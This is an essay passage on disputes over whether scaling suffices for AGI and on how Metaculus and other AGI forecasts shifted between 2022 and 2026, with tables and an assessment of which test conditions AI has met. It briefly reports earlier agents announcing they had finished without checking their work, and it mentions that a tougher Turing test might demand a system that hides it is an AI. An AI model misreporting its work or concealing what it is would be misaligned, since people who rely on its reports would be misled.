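METR notes other limits to these numbers. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real work. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who knew the project would often finish faster. The estimates are also very uncertain. For Opus 4.5, METR's range for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

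The columnist in Infobae describes the same weakness in agents he built. Until 2025, they got lost after about ten steps. They announced that they had finished without checking, forgot the middle of long jobs, and could not recover when a tool returned an error. He says these faults are now less common but still occur, and he partly credits harnesses that check the work before accepting it. This is the kind of engineering de Freitas had in mind, though it also consists of hand-written rules like those Marcus wanted.

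### Where the two camps stand now

Marcus (2026) said in late May that the laboratories' use of symbolic tools confirmed what he had argued for 30 years. In an interview published on 7 November, he also accused the companies of hiding their use of these tools because a simple story about size attracts money more easily. Infobae rejects the accusation of secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published articles about harnesses, though they call the work software engineering and avoid the word "symbolic". Marcus also dismisses the present additions as "patches" and says the field has to start from scratch. This seems at odds with his calling Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model, but he has long described neurosymbolic AI as only a starting point, with better knowledge, reasoning and models of the world still to come.

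Yann LeCun, who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found his own company, still says that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. In an interview reported by Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, he described them as systems with enormous memories that don't invent new solutions. He said that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read, but that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch. Kevlin Henney had complained in 2022 that people learn from much less data than models do, whereas LeCun thinks the child has more data and that it is better. His remark about invention is hard to reconcile with the Olympiad results, since those problems were new. His point about the physical world has more support, because progress has been slowest on kitchen tasks.

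LeCun and Marcus agree that scale is not enough but disagree about what to add. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. According to the same article, Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" de Freitas had endorsed, told Nature that adding hand-made symbolic elements is "probably a mistake". But according to Marcus, Sutton now criticises language models in terms Marcus could have used himself, and both want systems that learn how the world works.

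Ilya Sutskever, the other person de Freitas had declared right, has moved away from the 2022 position. In November 2025 he said that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling, doubted that a hundred times more scale would change everything, and concluded that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers" (quoted in Whatcott, 2025, *We've Crossed the AGI Humility Threshold*). Whatcott reads this as a complete retreat. But Sutskever soon added that scaling would keep bringing improvements, though something important would still be missing, which is very close to what LeCun wrote in May 2022.

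Demis Hassabis is more hopeful about scale. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that laboratories must push it as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that one or two more big breakthroughs would be needed. De Freitas has moved from DeepMind to Microsoft since his 2022 thread, which remains his best-known statement on the subject.

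In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of the 475 specialists who responded thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence, according to Infobae. Their answers depend heavily on what they took "current approaches" to include, since some may have been thinking of GPT-4 and others of models trained to reason. The survey also came before most of the results described here.

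Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on what "scaling" means. LeCun and Hassabis differ over whether networks that predict text and video will learn enough about the physical world to act in it. How well robots perform in unfamiliar kitchens will eventually show who is right. Sutton and Marcus differ over whether hand-built structure will still be worth having as models improve. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, offered some evidence on this in July 2026. According to Infobae, he said that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them, and that nearly everything left apart from the visual interface is security, permissions and automatic checks. Sutton would expect the deletions, though Marcus could reply that the checks are still there.

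## What the AGI forecasts have done since 2022

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, forecasters on Metaculus expected weakly general AI in 2028. In July 2026, after almost four years of much stronger systems, their forecast was about the same, at August 2028.

The site's stricter question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). A copy of its conditions in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and a robotics test, in which the system must assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions. The medians for both questions since October 2022 are:

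| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Stricter question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| Before 21 December 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | Anthony's question |
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
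| 22 February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – | Anthony's question |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – | Anthony's question |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
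| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | Metaculus |

The entries for 24 March 2023 are approximate because the post gave expected waits ("a little over two years" and "about 10") rather than dates.

After spring 2023 the date for weakly general AI moved later almost as fast as the calendar. In December 2024 the median was about 24 months away. In July 2026, 19 months later, it was about 25 months away. Forecasters can be consistent and still do this. Suppose they think that, in any year the question is still open, it has the same chance $p$ of resolving. The median is then always two years away if

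$$(1-p)^2 = 0.5, \qquad p \approx 0.29$$

But $p$ should rise if new models come closer to passing the tests. A wait that stays at two years suggests forecasters thought the new models were not removing whatever kept the question open.

Between July and October 2026, the wait then fell to about ten months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period, and its skill at unfamiliar games is one obvious possible reason, though the median alone can't show why forecasts changed. The date under the stricter conditions also moved almost two years earlier, although robots had made no comparable progress in assembling model cars. Some people may therefore be basing their forecasts on their general impression of AI instead of the written conditions.

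In the October reading, Metaculus's lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, so forecasters gave a one-in-four chance to dates that were mostly in the past. That can make sense because the question resolves to the day when someone first publicly describes a qualifying system, and people may agree only later that it qualified. Some forecasters may also not have updated their answers.

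There is little evidence that the Metaculus community is good at long-range AI questions. In the discussion of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, Vasco Grilo reported that the community's average Brier score a year before questions resolved was 0.145 for all topics and 0.254 for AI. Always answering 50% would score slightly better on AI, at 0.25. The AI figure comes from only 13 questions, so it shows that the forecasts have no established record of accuracy, not that they are worthless.

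### Which tests AI has passed

In March 2023 a participant in the same discussion asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI, since GPT-4 already seemed to have more than a weak form of general intelligence. Erich Grunewald replied that people were forecasting whether a system would meet a specific list of conditions.

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four tests as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026): the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game remained. His count is a fair summary of what AI can do, but it combines three models where the question requires one system, and the individual results are less clear-cut.

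#### Conversation

The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in March 2025. Judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, but only 36% of the time without that instruction.

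Nobody can win the Loebner Silver Prize any more, since the contest was last held in 2019, but the question accepts any test "of the type". Whether five minutes is long enough is a matter of judgment. A determined judge could also expose most commercial chatbots by asking for something that companies train their models to refuse. Passing a tougher test might require a system that hides that it is an AI, and few companies have a commercial reason to build one.

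#### Pronouns and school mathematics

OpenAI reported Winogrande scores of 77.7% for GPT-3 and later 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the required 90%. Smaller networks fine-tuned for the test did pass 90%, and the best models of 2026 probably would too. Laboratories seldom publish Winogrande scores now because they prefer harder tests, so there is less formal evidence than Mollick's tally suggests.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, and the Metaculus question requires only the 75th. OpenAI supplied images only for the problems that needed them, while the question requires the system to work from pictures of the pages. Current models can easily read such pictures. Metaculus appears to have dropped the limit on SAT exams in the training data, the only clear change to the conditions.

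#### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game is the only one of the four tests that requires a system to learn during the test. The player explores a temple by climbing ladders, jumping over skulls and collecting keys. Points are rare, and one badly timed jump is fatal, so an agent that starts with random moves almost never earns a reward to learn from. DeepMind's first Atari network scored zero on this game.

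Later agents did much better, but they needed far too much practice. In September 2022 DeepMind described an agent that beat the average human score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set after 390 million frames of each. At 60 frames a second, that is

$$\frac{390 \times 10^6}{60 \times 3{,}600} \approx 1{,}800 \text{ hours}$$

or 18 times the limit in the Metaculus question. Beating the average score doesn't require exploring all 24 rooms, either.

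A language model has an advantage here because its training already covers what keys and ladders are for. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay from 2025, describes a trial of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen. Operator played a simple game built to resemble the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. It recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't detect that it was climbing. It finished after a person told it to keep pressing "up". The essay concludes that Operator satisfied the original intention of the game test. That conclusion is too generous, because the test requires a system to learn from the screen, and Operator could not do that.

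General models played games much better in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Both Pokémon Red and the ARC games pause until the player acts, so neither tests whether a model can time a jump.

Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, is a closer comparison. In September an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had Astra play it from beginning to end, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run, which CozyBlaze said was not a benchmark, took 3,336 tool calls and would have cost $571 at OpenAI's prices. Modified software paused the game while Astra was thinking and gave it its character's position. The Metaculus question might allow such pauses in Montezuma's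 Revenge, because its limit is the "equivalent" of 100 hours of real-time play, which seems to count time in the game. It would not allow the position data, because the model may use only what is on the screen.

A model like Astra could probably pass the game test, or come close, if someone set it up properly. There seems to be no published attempt that follows the rules. A language model has probably read web walkthroughs of this famous game, so judges could disagree about whether a model that knows the route in advance has learned the game.

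#### One system for everything

One bettor in the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* chose "no" because of the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. Requiring a single system is a much smaller obstacle in 2026 than it was in 2022. Leading models can converse, read images, solve math problems and operate software, so one of them could attempt all four tests and explain what it was doing.

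Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) covers only the game and allows 30 minutes of learning rather than 100 hours. In 2025 the median forecast among 61 people was the first half of 2026, about a year before the date for weakly general AI. If they were right, learning the game was not the only obstacle to meeting the criteria for weakly general AI. But they were a small group, and their question may not require all 24 rooms.

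The question probably remains open because of the game test, which nobody with a suitable system has much reason to attempt. A company would have to run all four tests on the same model, and it would gain little prestige from passing a list written in 2020.

### Johnston's forecast and the 2042 median

If the question is still open after 31 December 2026, the date David Johnston chose after Gato will have been too early. If it resolves in September 2027, as forecasters expected in October 2026, his date will have been about a year too early, and the community's median from early 2022 will have been about fifteen years too late. The October 2022 median of 2028 would also be close.

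One question isn't enough to judge who assigned better probabilities, since a forecaster with a median of 2042 might still have given 2027 a fair chance. But 2042 now looks much too late for these four tests.

Johnston's date was more accurate than his reasoning. He had doubted that anyone would want to combine language and games in one system, and Gato removed that doubt. Laboratories have since built systems that can do both, but nobody has bothered to demonstrate the particular combination the question requires, so his original doubt describes the situation in 2026 quite well. His forecast came close because the abilities arrived sooner than most people had expected.

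### Other forecasts in 2026

Other forecasters give dates from 2027 to 2050, but they are not all predicting the same thing. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone can score such predictions, compares three of them:

| Forecaster | Published | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
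| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI can replace people in all the coding at an AI laboratory | 2028 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | 2050 |

The State of AI Report scores its own predictions every year, which is better practice than most. Of the ten it made in 2025, it counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. Lee points out that nobody can apply this rule to an AGI prediction with no stated conditions.

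The expert panel's definition is far more demanding than Metaculus' four tests. A system could explore every room of Montezuma's Revenge and still be a poor lawyer. The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the even-odds date is the one by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated, because

$$0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625$$

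and that date must be later than 2050. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given 2060 for an easier set of tests, so even this cautious group seems to expect AGI sooner than it did, although the members and the wording have changed.

The superforecasters' recent record suggests that their AGI forecasts may still be too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. This is good evidence about short-term measures of progress but weaker evidence about 2050, because AI can beat forecasts on benchmarks for years before it can do nearly all office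 work at a professional standard.

Specialists' dates also moved in both directions. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* describes experts whose expected dates for AGI moved later over 2025, then earlier again within months. Its reasons for the reversal include agents that complete a full day's software work and the very fast growth of Anthropic's revenue. The forecast on the stricter Metaculus question moved similarly, from 2030 in February 2025 to 2033 that October and back to 2030 a year later.

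The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November 2026, in response to a METR report on AI development inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi gave slightly less than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, disagreeing with the project's higher estimate. He agreed with the direction of its update but thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the laboratories had already described their own pace. This complaint is more convincing here than when Yudkowsky made it about Metaculus in 2022, because the companies had published their claims before the METR report. Still, forecasters who didn't trust the companies' accounts had good reason to wait for outsiders to check them.

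### Gato's effect compared with ChatGPT's

On the question about weakly general AI, the two shifts look about equal when measured by the expected wait, which roughly halved each time. Around Gato's release, it fell from about eleven years to about six. Between October 2022 and spring 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it fell from between five and six years to less than three. Other systems also contributed to both shifts.

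The difference is clearer on the stricter question. Its median moved to 2035 after Gato but was back at 2043 by September 2022. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 it moved to the early 2030s, and every later reading in the table falls between 2030 and 2033. Many of the forecasters who kept the date early were probably newcomers, since The Decoder counted 747 forecasters on the weaker question in spring 2023 and there were about 1,800 by October 2026.

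The contrast is clearest in surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in 2016 and about 2060 in a survey that ran from June to August 2022, so Gato and the other results of that spring had not brought the date much closer. By October 2023, after a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved 13 years closer, to 2047.

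Forecasters rarely mention Gato now. The Decoder attributed the change in Metaculus forecasts mainly to language models, even though most of the weaker question's drop from 2042 to 2026 came before ChatGPT. Metaculus lets users list "key factors" that might change a forecast, and Gato is not among the leading ones on either question. This is weak evidence because not every listed factor seems serious, and those on Anthony's question include an AI enrolling at a Viennese art school.

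*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* is an exception and guesses that a scaled-up Gato could probably get through Montezuma's Revenge without special training. A larger version trained by imitation might well play the game, but researchers would still have to show that it could learn from its own play, which nobody showed Gato doing with any game.
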